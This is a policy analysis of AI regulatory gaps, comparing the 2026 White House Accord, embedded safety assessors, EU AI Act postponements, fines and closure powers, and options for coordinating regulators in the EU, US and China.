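The American counterpart is a set of promises by companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor should also assess them. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

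The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the safeguards, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

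The Accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and they may start work a month before they have any standard to audit against. Each company's standards are internal, so a company with weak standards could pass an honest audit. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

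### If a company breaks the Accord

The Accord specifies no consequences for a breach, and Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks argues that existing law already punishes companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

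A broken promise can still have legal effects. When the Biden White House announced similar commitments in 2023, a law firm's article, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the FTC could enforce them, since breaking a public promise can be a deceptive practice. But the International Center for Law & Economics points out that deception ordinarily requires a material statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A company's promise to form a board committee may not meet that test, because few people choose a chatbot for that reason.

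The FTC may be reluctant to act. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that deceive consumers. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

Enforcement is more likely in California. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and prohibits materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company wrote the Accord's audit into its framework and then skipped it, the state could seek a penalty, though the company could avoid this by leaving the audit out of the framework.

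Outsiders also need to be able to read a company's commitments to tell whether it has broken them. The administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, based on an executive order of 2 June. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework.

The signatories described the Accord as a first step. The Accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

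### Assessors inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside assessors before the White House set its deadlines. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

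OpenAI followed in November by announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Even narrow redactions can matter. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important point.

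The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners publish much less than METR, because their reports on individual banks are confidential. But they work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can tell the public that something is wrong, and has no power to make Anthropic fix it. (China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards let developers commission outside assessments, The Straits Times notes.)

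### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's rules on high-risk systems are binding law, but they have not started to apply. They include duties to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and allow human oversight. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

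The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 mainly because the technical standards were late. It had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. Many governments had also failed to name their supervisory authorities on time. The Commission argued that companies would pay more to comply if they had to guess what the standards would contain. Executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

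The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so another delay to the standards won't automatically postpone the duties.

More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of changes to digital law, calling it a historic rollback of people's rights. Critics of the delay also point out that the standards are optional. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act, but it can show compliance in other ways. For seven of the eight headings in Annex III, all except biometrics, providers assess their own systems without an outside body, so missing standards did not stop them from selling those systems.

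The Commission's argument is stronger for small firms, which can't easily work out for themselves what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. Its point about missing authorities is also fair, since a duty that nobody can enforce doesn't cover a risk. But the delay has a lasting drawback, because the Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay outside the rules for years, while an identical tool launched in January 2028 has to comply. The postponement added sixteen months of products to the exempt group. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were already on the market.

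### Older laws that apply in the meantime

Until the new dates, older laws cover parts of most of the listed uses.

| Use | What already applies | What is missing until the new date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring and managing workers | GDPR limits on fully automated decisions, equality law, and the Platform Work Directive for gig workers | Testing and documentation by the software's maker |
| Credit scoring | GDPR, and the new Consumer Credit Directive's right to human review | Checks on training data by the supplier |
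| Education | GDPR and equality law | Accuracy requirements for grading and admissions software |
| Policing | Law Enforcement Directive on data protection, and the AI Act's bans on some predictive policing and face recognition | Logs, registration and required human oversight |
| Critical infrastructure | NIS2 cybersecurity duties | Safety requirements specific to AI |
| AI in medical devices | Medical Devices Regulation, usually with an outside assessment | Duties specific to AI, until August 2028 |

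Some of these protections are recent. The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, and member states had until 2 December to implement the Platform Work Directive. The latter requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. Migration and the courts depend more on data protection law and general fundamental rights.

The GDPR's limits on automated decisions are also broader than they look. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. A recruitment score might count too, if employers nearly always follow it.

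Most of these laws, however, bind the organization that uses a system, not the company that built it. A rejected applicant can complain about the employer's decision, but until December 2027 the AI Act does not require the software's maker to check whether the ranking works equally well for men and women. Medical devices are much better covered because manufacturers must already show that their products are safe before selling them.

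### How large the fines are

The table shows the maximum fine that a developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion a year would face under several rules, and how long it would take the developer to earn the amount of each fine.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 7 percent of worldwide turnover | 26 days |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | 5 percent of turnover | 18 days |
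| EU AI Act, most other duties | 3 percent of worldwide turnover | 11 days |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation, from January 2027 | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan | About 15 minutes |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| China's companion measures | 200,000 yuan | 19 seconds |
| White House Accord | None | None |

Penalties differ as much within China as they do between China and the EU. The CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022 over its handling of data, which was more than 4 percent of a year's revenue. A Chinese company can therefore face a far larger fine for mishandling a user's personal data than for making the same user emotionally dependent. The FTC can also impose large penalties. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019, but it had broken an earlier FTC order, and a first deceptive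 act usually carries no civil penalty.

A company that cared only about money would compare the fine with the cost of complying. Even if the state were certain to find every violation, the maximum fine under SB 53 would justify a safeguard costing $10 million a year only if the state counted at least ten violations a year. Under the EU's 3 percent maximum, or $1.5 billion, the safeguard would be worth buying if the yearly chance of the full fine exceeded 0.67 percent. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real threshold is higher. Companies care about their reputations too, and many would buy the safeguard anyway.

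### When a regulator can close the service

The size of a fine matters less if a regulator can stop the company from operating. A Chinese companion app that earned 100 million yuan a year would lose about 8 million yuan if it were closed for a month, about 40 times the maximum fine under the companion measures. The largest platforms had withdrawn their companion features by the day those measures took effect, when no one had been fined under them.

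Italy offers a rough comparison of an order and a fine against the same company. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Within a month, OpenAI had published more information about its use of data, added a way to object to training, introduced an age check and restored the service. The authority did not fine OpenAI until December 2024, and a court annulled the €15 million fine fifteen months later. The order achieved more in four weeks than the fine did in over a year, though OpenAI was a much smaller company in 2023 and may have been keener to avoid conflict with European regulators.

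The threat of closure has limits. Closing a service harms its users as well as the company, so a regulator will hesitate to close one that millions of people need for work, and the company knows this. A nudification site can reopen under another name. Closing a service also doesn't help when the danger comes from internal testing, as it did at OpenAI in July, although an order to stop the tests might have worked.

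The EU's AI Act allows both fines and orders to companies. National authorities can order a company to withdraw an unsafe system, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. To change how a company operates, the state's Attorney General has to seek a court order under general law, as he is doing in the OpenAI case. SB 53's low maximum penalty therefore matters more than the much lower maximum in China's companion measures.

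## Ways to close a gap, and what each one costs

A higher fine helps only where a duty already exists. Where there is no duty, governments have five main tools: a dedicated new rule, a wider definition, a general safety duty, liability after harm occurs, and better coordination among regulators. They address different coverage questions and work at different speeds, and each creates new gaps or overlaps.

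### A dedicated new rule

A dedicated rule specifies a harm, the systems that cause it and the company that must prevent it. It suits cases where existing laws cover the system but not the harm, because its drafters can answer all six coverage questions in one text.

A new rule can close a gap quickly. The CAC published its draft measures on AI companions in December 2025, and they bound providers less than seven months later. The EU's nudification ban took about eleven months from the Grok scandal, largely because legislators could add it to an AI Act amendment they were already negotiating. EU law usually takes longer. The AI Act's duties for hiring software will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

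The American rule on remote access to chips took effect three days after its release, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to collect public comments first. But officials had known about the rental loophole for years, so most of the delay came before anyone started drafting.

A narrow rule creates a new gap wherever its definition ends, as the companion measures did for tutoring apps. It can also displace general law that was protecting people. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The FDA had approved the catheter after its strictest review, and a 1976 law bars states from adding their own requirements for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the law also blocked the family's negligence claims. Patients injured by devices that had gone through a lighter review could still sue, so those injured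 by the more strictly reviewed devices had fewer rights. An AI law could also block ordinary lawsuits unless its drafters state that it does not.

### A wider definition, or a designation

Officials can also extend existing duties to more systems, as the Commission did when it designated ChatGPT a search engine. This closes gaps in which systems the duties cover. It is fairly quick if an existing law allows it, but otherwise takes as long as any other legislation.

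The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, treat rivals and customers, but its power over chatbots is uncertain. It applies to ten "core platform services", including search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, and the list does not mention chatbots. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices, so a chatbot that orders a taxi fits the definition better than one that only answers questions.

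The DMA High Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* accepts that regulators still need to clarify how far the DMA covers AI services. The group brings together European data protection, competition, consumer, media and telecoms regulators. The paper notes that an AI feature may be part of a service already on the DMA's list of covered services or a separate service, and that this affects which law applies. An AI summary above Google's search results would presumably be part of the search engine, while the same model in its own app might not be. To add chatbots to the list, the Commission would have to hold a market investigation and then propose new legislation.

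Widening a definition costs more than designating individual companies. Suppose that a lower threshold would cover 200 more companies, that compliance would cost each €100,000 a year, and that four of them pose a serious risk. The companies would pay €20 million a year in total, or €5 million for each high-risk company. If a regulator instead designated companies individually and found three of the four, those three would pay €300,000 a year in total, but the regulator would have to investigate and would miss the fourth. Designation is the better choice when a regulator can see the risk from outside, for example from user numbers or a published model, but it works poorly for internal testing, where the regulator may not know that a system exists.

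The main drawback of both methods is that they rely on duties written for something else. A regulator that stretches a definition too far also risks losing in court, which would reopen a gap that people had for years assumed was closed.

### A general duty behind the specific ones

A general duty requires a company to be safe or fair without listing the ways it could fail, so it also covers risks that lawmakers did not foresee.

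The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe and covers risks that more specific EU safety laws leave out. A recital of the AI Act calls it a "safety net" for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk.

Suppose a sports watch's AI running coach keeps urging a man with a weak heart to speed up. If the watch is not a medical device, the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply. The General Product Safety Regulation does, and it requires companies to consider a product's learning and predictive functions when they assess its safety. If the man collapses, the manufacturer must report the accident, and an authority can order a recall.

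The regulation protects consumers' health and safety, so it would not help the flat owners whose €8,000 went to a criminal. Its recitals mention mental health, and it might therefore cover a talking toy that makes a child dependent on it. Lawyers disagree about whether an app sold without a device is a "product", so it is doubtful that the regulation covers companion apps.

Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. The Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. For example, if a hospital's triage software passed all its tests but gave too low a priority to patients who describe their pain in a second language, the authority could act without proving that the maker had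 broken a rule.

Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to software that prices car insurance, even if that software is harmful. It also probably won't apply to anything until the postponed high-risk rules start. Article 93 gives the Commission a similar power over general-purpose models when an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk.

American workplace law shows how a general duty works in practice. In February 2010 a killer whale drowned Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida. No federal safety rule mentioned killer whales. Six months later the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cited SeaWorld under a 1970 law that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. The final fine for that violation was only $7,000, but the company also had to keep trainers behind barriers or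 at a distance during shows. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2014 by two votes to one, with Judge Brett Kavanaugh asking in dissent whether the agency could also ban tackling in football.

The agency acted within months, but only after a death, and the company couldn't be sure of its duties until the litigation ended four years later. AI companies also complain about vague duties. The complaint is fair, but it is weaker coming from a company that has already received several warnings about a hazard.

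The broadest general duty in American law on AI comes from the FTC's power over unfair practices. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the FTC could sue the Wyndham hotel chain over weak security that had exposed more than 600,000 customers' card details, although no statute specifically required hotels to secure their computers. In 2018 another court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required "reasonable" security without specifying what that meant. A regulator that relies on a general duty therefore has to work out specific requirements for each company.

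Such a duty also changes depending on who enforces it. The law firm Merits & Tree lists a draft FTC policy statement from July 2026 on manipulating the output of AI systems. President Trump had told the agency to address that subject in his order on state AI laws. The draft is based on the same statute that an earlier FTC used to make companies delete models.

### Liability after harm

Liability closes the gap over which party is responsible by letting a court decide who should pay after the harm has happened. Even if no statute assigned the duty beforehand, a judge can consider what the developer, software firm and deployer could each have done to prevent the harm.

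In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their own risks than regulators do, and worse when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to sue.

Both weaknesses matter for AI. Suppose a company's system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing €1 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing €2 million a year would halve that risk. The safeguard would reduce the expected damage by €5 million a year. But a company with assets of only €50 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only €250,000 a year. The company would not buy it, even if the courts worked perfectly.

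Legislators could require insurance. A €1 billion policy would cost this company at least €10 million a year without the safeguard and about half that with it, so buying the safeguard would save it money. But a company this size might be unable to afford either premium and have to close, which would be a good result only if its product is worth less than the risk. Insurers may also refuse to sell the policy. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

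The other weakness is that people rarely sue over small losses, even when many people are affected. If an online shop's AI agent overcharges a million customers by €20 each, hardly anyone will sue. The EU partly solves this by letting consumer organizations bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act, but such an action requires a breach of the Act.

Liability is a slow way to close a gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive starts to apply more than four years after the Commission proposed it, and an injured person must then bring a case, which may take years more. A company may pay both damages and a fine for the same conduct, but this overlap is usually deliberate, because the fine goes to the state and the damages go to the victim.

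### Joint rules and joint guidance

Coordination is meant for cases where several authorities could act on a risk but none does, or where they interpret the same conduct differently.

Chinese ministries often issue rules jointly. The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued the ethics review measures (Zhu, 2026, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*). Five agencies issued the companion measures, and three issued the opinions on AI agents. When a subject falls within the powers of more than one ministry, China's Legislation Law requires either a joint rule or a State Council regulation. Each agency can then enforce the shared text in its own field, so a companion company can't exploit differences between the police's rules and the market regulator's.

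Joint enforcement has reached a large scale. Merits & Tree reports that by July 2026 the CAC's campaign against unlawful AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. These figures count enforcement actions, mostly against breaches of rules that already existed. A joint rule still can't give its signatories powers that none of them had, and all of them have to agree on the text.

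In the EU, the Court of Justice has made cooperation between regulators a legal duty. Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook to stop combining people's data from different services without their consent, partly because it considered this a breach of the GDPR. In 2023 the court ruled that a competition authority may take a GDPR breach into account when deciding whether a company has abused its market power, but must consult the data protection authorities and may not contradict their decisions. The ruling softens the principle that an authority enforces one duty at a time, although the competition authority still had to prove a breach of competition law.

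Joint guidance takes less effort than some other forms of coordination. Graux and colleagues recommend that the EU start by issuing it and by letting one impact assessment count under both the AI Act and the GDPR. They suggest small amendments next, and merging some of the laws only in the long term. The DMA High Level Group cites planned joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR as an example of coordination.

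The group's paper also shows that guidance is much better at fixing overlaps than gaps. It lists five EU laws that restrict manipulative design, including the AI Act and the DSA, and calls for common standards for what companies must disclose. It warns that inconsistent interpretation could lead to both too much and too little enforcement. Its main proposal is for the regulators to keep working on how to cooperate. That work could spare a company from writing five different notices about the same interface, but it would not create a duty for a harm that all five laws miss.

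### The council that was supposed to claim orphan risks

A stronger form of coordination is to set up a body that can find risks nobody supervises and assign them to someone. The best-known example comes from US financial regulation.

Before 2008, state regulators oversaw the insurance companies within the insurance group AIG. A separate subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, on more than $500 billion of debt. State regulators did not treat the swaps as insurance, and a federal law of 2000 kept most of them outside the control of the derivatives and securities regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, supervised the whole group because AIG also owned a small savings bank.

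That agency could have restricted the swaps business, and its acting director admitted to Congress in 2009 that it should have acted sooner. By then the Federal Reserve had lent AIG $85 billion to prevent its collapse, and the government's total commitment had reached about $180 billion. The failure was therefore due partly to a gap in regulation and partly to a regulator that did not understand, or did not use, its power.

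Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs the Council, and its members include the heads of the main financial regulators. If a non-bank company's failure could threaten the country's financial stability, the Council can place the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's. It has used this power on four companies.

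| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The Council released it after it had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The Council released it after it had sold most of its business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | The Council released it, the last of the four |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge struck the designation down |

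MetLife sued and won. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that the Council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into trouble, and that it should have considered what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, under President Trump.

The GE Capital case looks like a success, because the company reduced the risk it posed so that it could escape supervision. The Prudential case is harder to defend. The legal scholar Jeremy Kress argued that Prudential was larger when it was released than when the Council designated it. Its release had more to do with changes in the Council's membership and thinking than with changes in the company.

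The Council was also slow. It first designated nonbank financial companies almost five years after the AIG rescue and three years after Congress gave it the power to do so. Its 2012 designations of eight payment and clearing companies have lasted better, probably because those companies already had federal supervisors and gained access to Federal Reserve accounts.

An AI council with the same powers could have assigned the risks of internal testing to one agency, but only if it had known about them. OpenAI's warnings in May and June 2026 stayed inside the company, so a reporting duty for unreleased systems would have to come first. Legislators would also need to state in the law whether the council must weigh costs and estimate the likelihood of harm, since MetLife won on those two points. Both are hard to estimate for a loss of control over an AI model, which has few precedents.

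Dodd-Frank gives the Council a gentler power that may suit AI better. The Council can recommend that an existing agency tighten its rules on an activity, and the agency must either do so or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't. A recommendation would not bind any individual company, so there would be less to sue over. It would also end the situation Buzbee described, in which an agency can ignore a shared problem without the public noticing.

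### The debate on one law for China

China's many measures have led some scholars to propose a different solution, a single law on AI. Four groups have published drafts.

| Draft | What it proposes |
| --- | --- |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | A dedicated AI regulator, licenses for high-risk activities and special duties for foundation models |
| China University of Political Science and Law, with other scholars | Rules graded by risk, closer control of advanced AI and fuller rules on liability |
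| Nanjing University, April 2026 | A 13-page "basic law" of principles, with details left to later rules |
| Zhejiang University, October 2026 | Specific rights for users, with less duplicate compliance and fewer procedures before launch |

Legal 500 describes the first two, AI Safety China the third and Caixin the fourth. None has legal force. The drafters see the law as more than a restraint. The 2024 draft in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) opens with promoting innovation and the healthy development of the industry.

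The Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing gives the fullest argument for a single law. Ministry rules rank too low to settle questions such as who pays for harm, who owns training data and whether people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The rules are also separate, so a company subject to several can face conflicting demands. Shen would keep the ministry rules for details and use the law to set the direction.

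The rank of a rule also limits its penalties. The State Council's 2021 instructions cap the fines that a ministry rule can introduce by itself at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where the violation has harmed people's lives or health, unless the State Council approves more. These are the maximum fines in the companion measures. The Personal Information Protection Law can set far higher fines because it is a statute. The CAC therefore could not have raised the fines by drafting the companion measures more carefully, but the national legislature could raise them by statute.

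Opponents mostly object to the timing. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology, according to AI Safety China. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that a law covering every industry could end up as a set of empty principles. He would wait until lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how industries use it and how well the current rules work, and meanwhile settle how training data may be used and what developers, providers and users are responsible for. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, thinks that responding quickly to new risks may matter more than designing a comprehensive system, though she sees China moving towards a fuller law.

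An October 2026 article in *Procuratorate Daily*, the newspaper of China's prosecutors, takes a position between the two. It warns that lawmaking by individual ministries easily produces a "governance gap", but reports that scholars also think it unrealistic to expect one comprehensive law in a single step.

China's official plans have moved towards AI legislation during 2026. Chambers, a legal guide, had described lawmakers as turning away from a standalone law and towards working within existing laws. On 11 May the State Council published a plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) notes that the plan also covers separate rules on data, computing power and algorithms. The plan released the same day by the legislature's Standing Committee was more cautious, calling for research and drafting,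 with deliberation to follow as circumstances allow. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, repeated that work on a "basic, comprehensive" law would speed up, Caixin reports.

The law has no official text yet, so it is at least a year away. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect about thirteen months after its first reading. At that pace, a draft that reached the legislature in early 2027 would take effect in early 2028.

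The law's content is as uncertain as its date. The law professor Yang Jianjun wants it to promote AI strongly and regulate it lightly, with only a minimum of firm limits. Such a law could be called comprehensive but close very few gaps, much like the AI provisions already in the Cybersecurity Law.

### What the AI Act's gaps suggest

The EU's AI Act is a comprehensive law, but it still has gaps of every kind. It leaves out most research done before a system is released, specialist biology models, car insurance pricing and, in nearly all cases, the emotional dependence of adults. Legislators added general-purpose models during the negotiations and nudification tools two years after adoption. A comprehensive law applies to many systems, but it names only the harms its drafters had in mind.

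Putting the rules in one law also means that one flaw or delay can affect many of them. An exemption in Article 2 of the EU's AI Act applies to every duty in the Act, whereas a bad exemption in a Chinese measure does not affect the other measures unless they contain it too. When the technical standards were late, a single amendment postponed the high-risk duties for hiring, credit, education and policing. The Act also left the EU's other digital laws in place.

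The Act has advantages over China's measures. It defines providers and deployers once for all sectors, and its maximum fines are high enough to worry a large company. An amendment closes a gap in 27 countries at once, as the nudification ban did, and the Commission can add high-risk uses without new legislation.

For China, this makes a stronger case for passing a statute than for passing a complete one. A short law could raise the maximum fines, define who is responsible for what, and add a general safety duty for risks that no measure mentions yet, while the ministries kept writing narrow rules quickly. The Nanjing draft is closest to this design, and it divides duties among developers, providers, deployers and users. However, its list of prohibited uses covers the manipulation of minors but not adults, so it could not replace the companion measures. A law of principles also closes a gap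 only if an authority can punish violations of those principles.

The table below matches each kind of gap to the tool that seems to fit it best.

| Kind of gap | Tool that fits | Example | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A definition or threshold leaves the system out | Wider definition, or designation of single companies | ChatGPT as a search engine | Duties written for another kind of service |
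| No rule names a harm that is already known | Dedicated rule | China's companion measures | New seams where the definition ends |
| Nobody foresaw the harm | General duty | Workplace safety law at SeaWorld | Uncertainty for companies, and action usually after the first victim |
| The duty falls on a company that can't reduce the risk | Duties divided by role, with liability behind them | EU Product Liability Directive | Slow cases, and companies too small to pay |
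| The provider is out of reach abroad | Duties on companies within reach | App stores and chip exporters | Lawful users lose access too |
| The duty has not started | Older laws in the meantime, and no exemption for products already on sale | Equality law for hiring software | Costly changes to existing products |
| The penalty is too weak | A statute with fines based on turnover and power to stop a service | China's Personal Information Protection Law | Years of legislation, and more cautious companies |
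| Several authorities could act and none does | One lead authority, or a council whose requests need an answer | Financial Stability Oversight Council | Lawsuits, and reversal by the next government |
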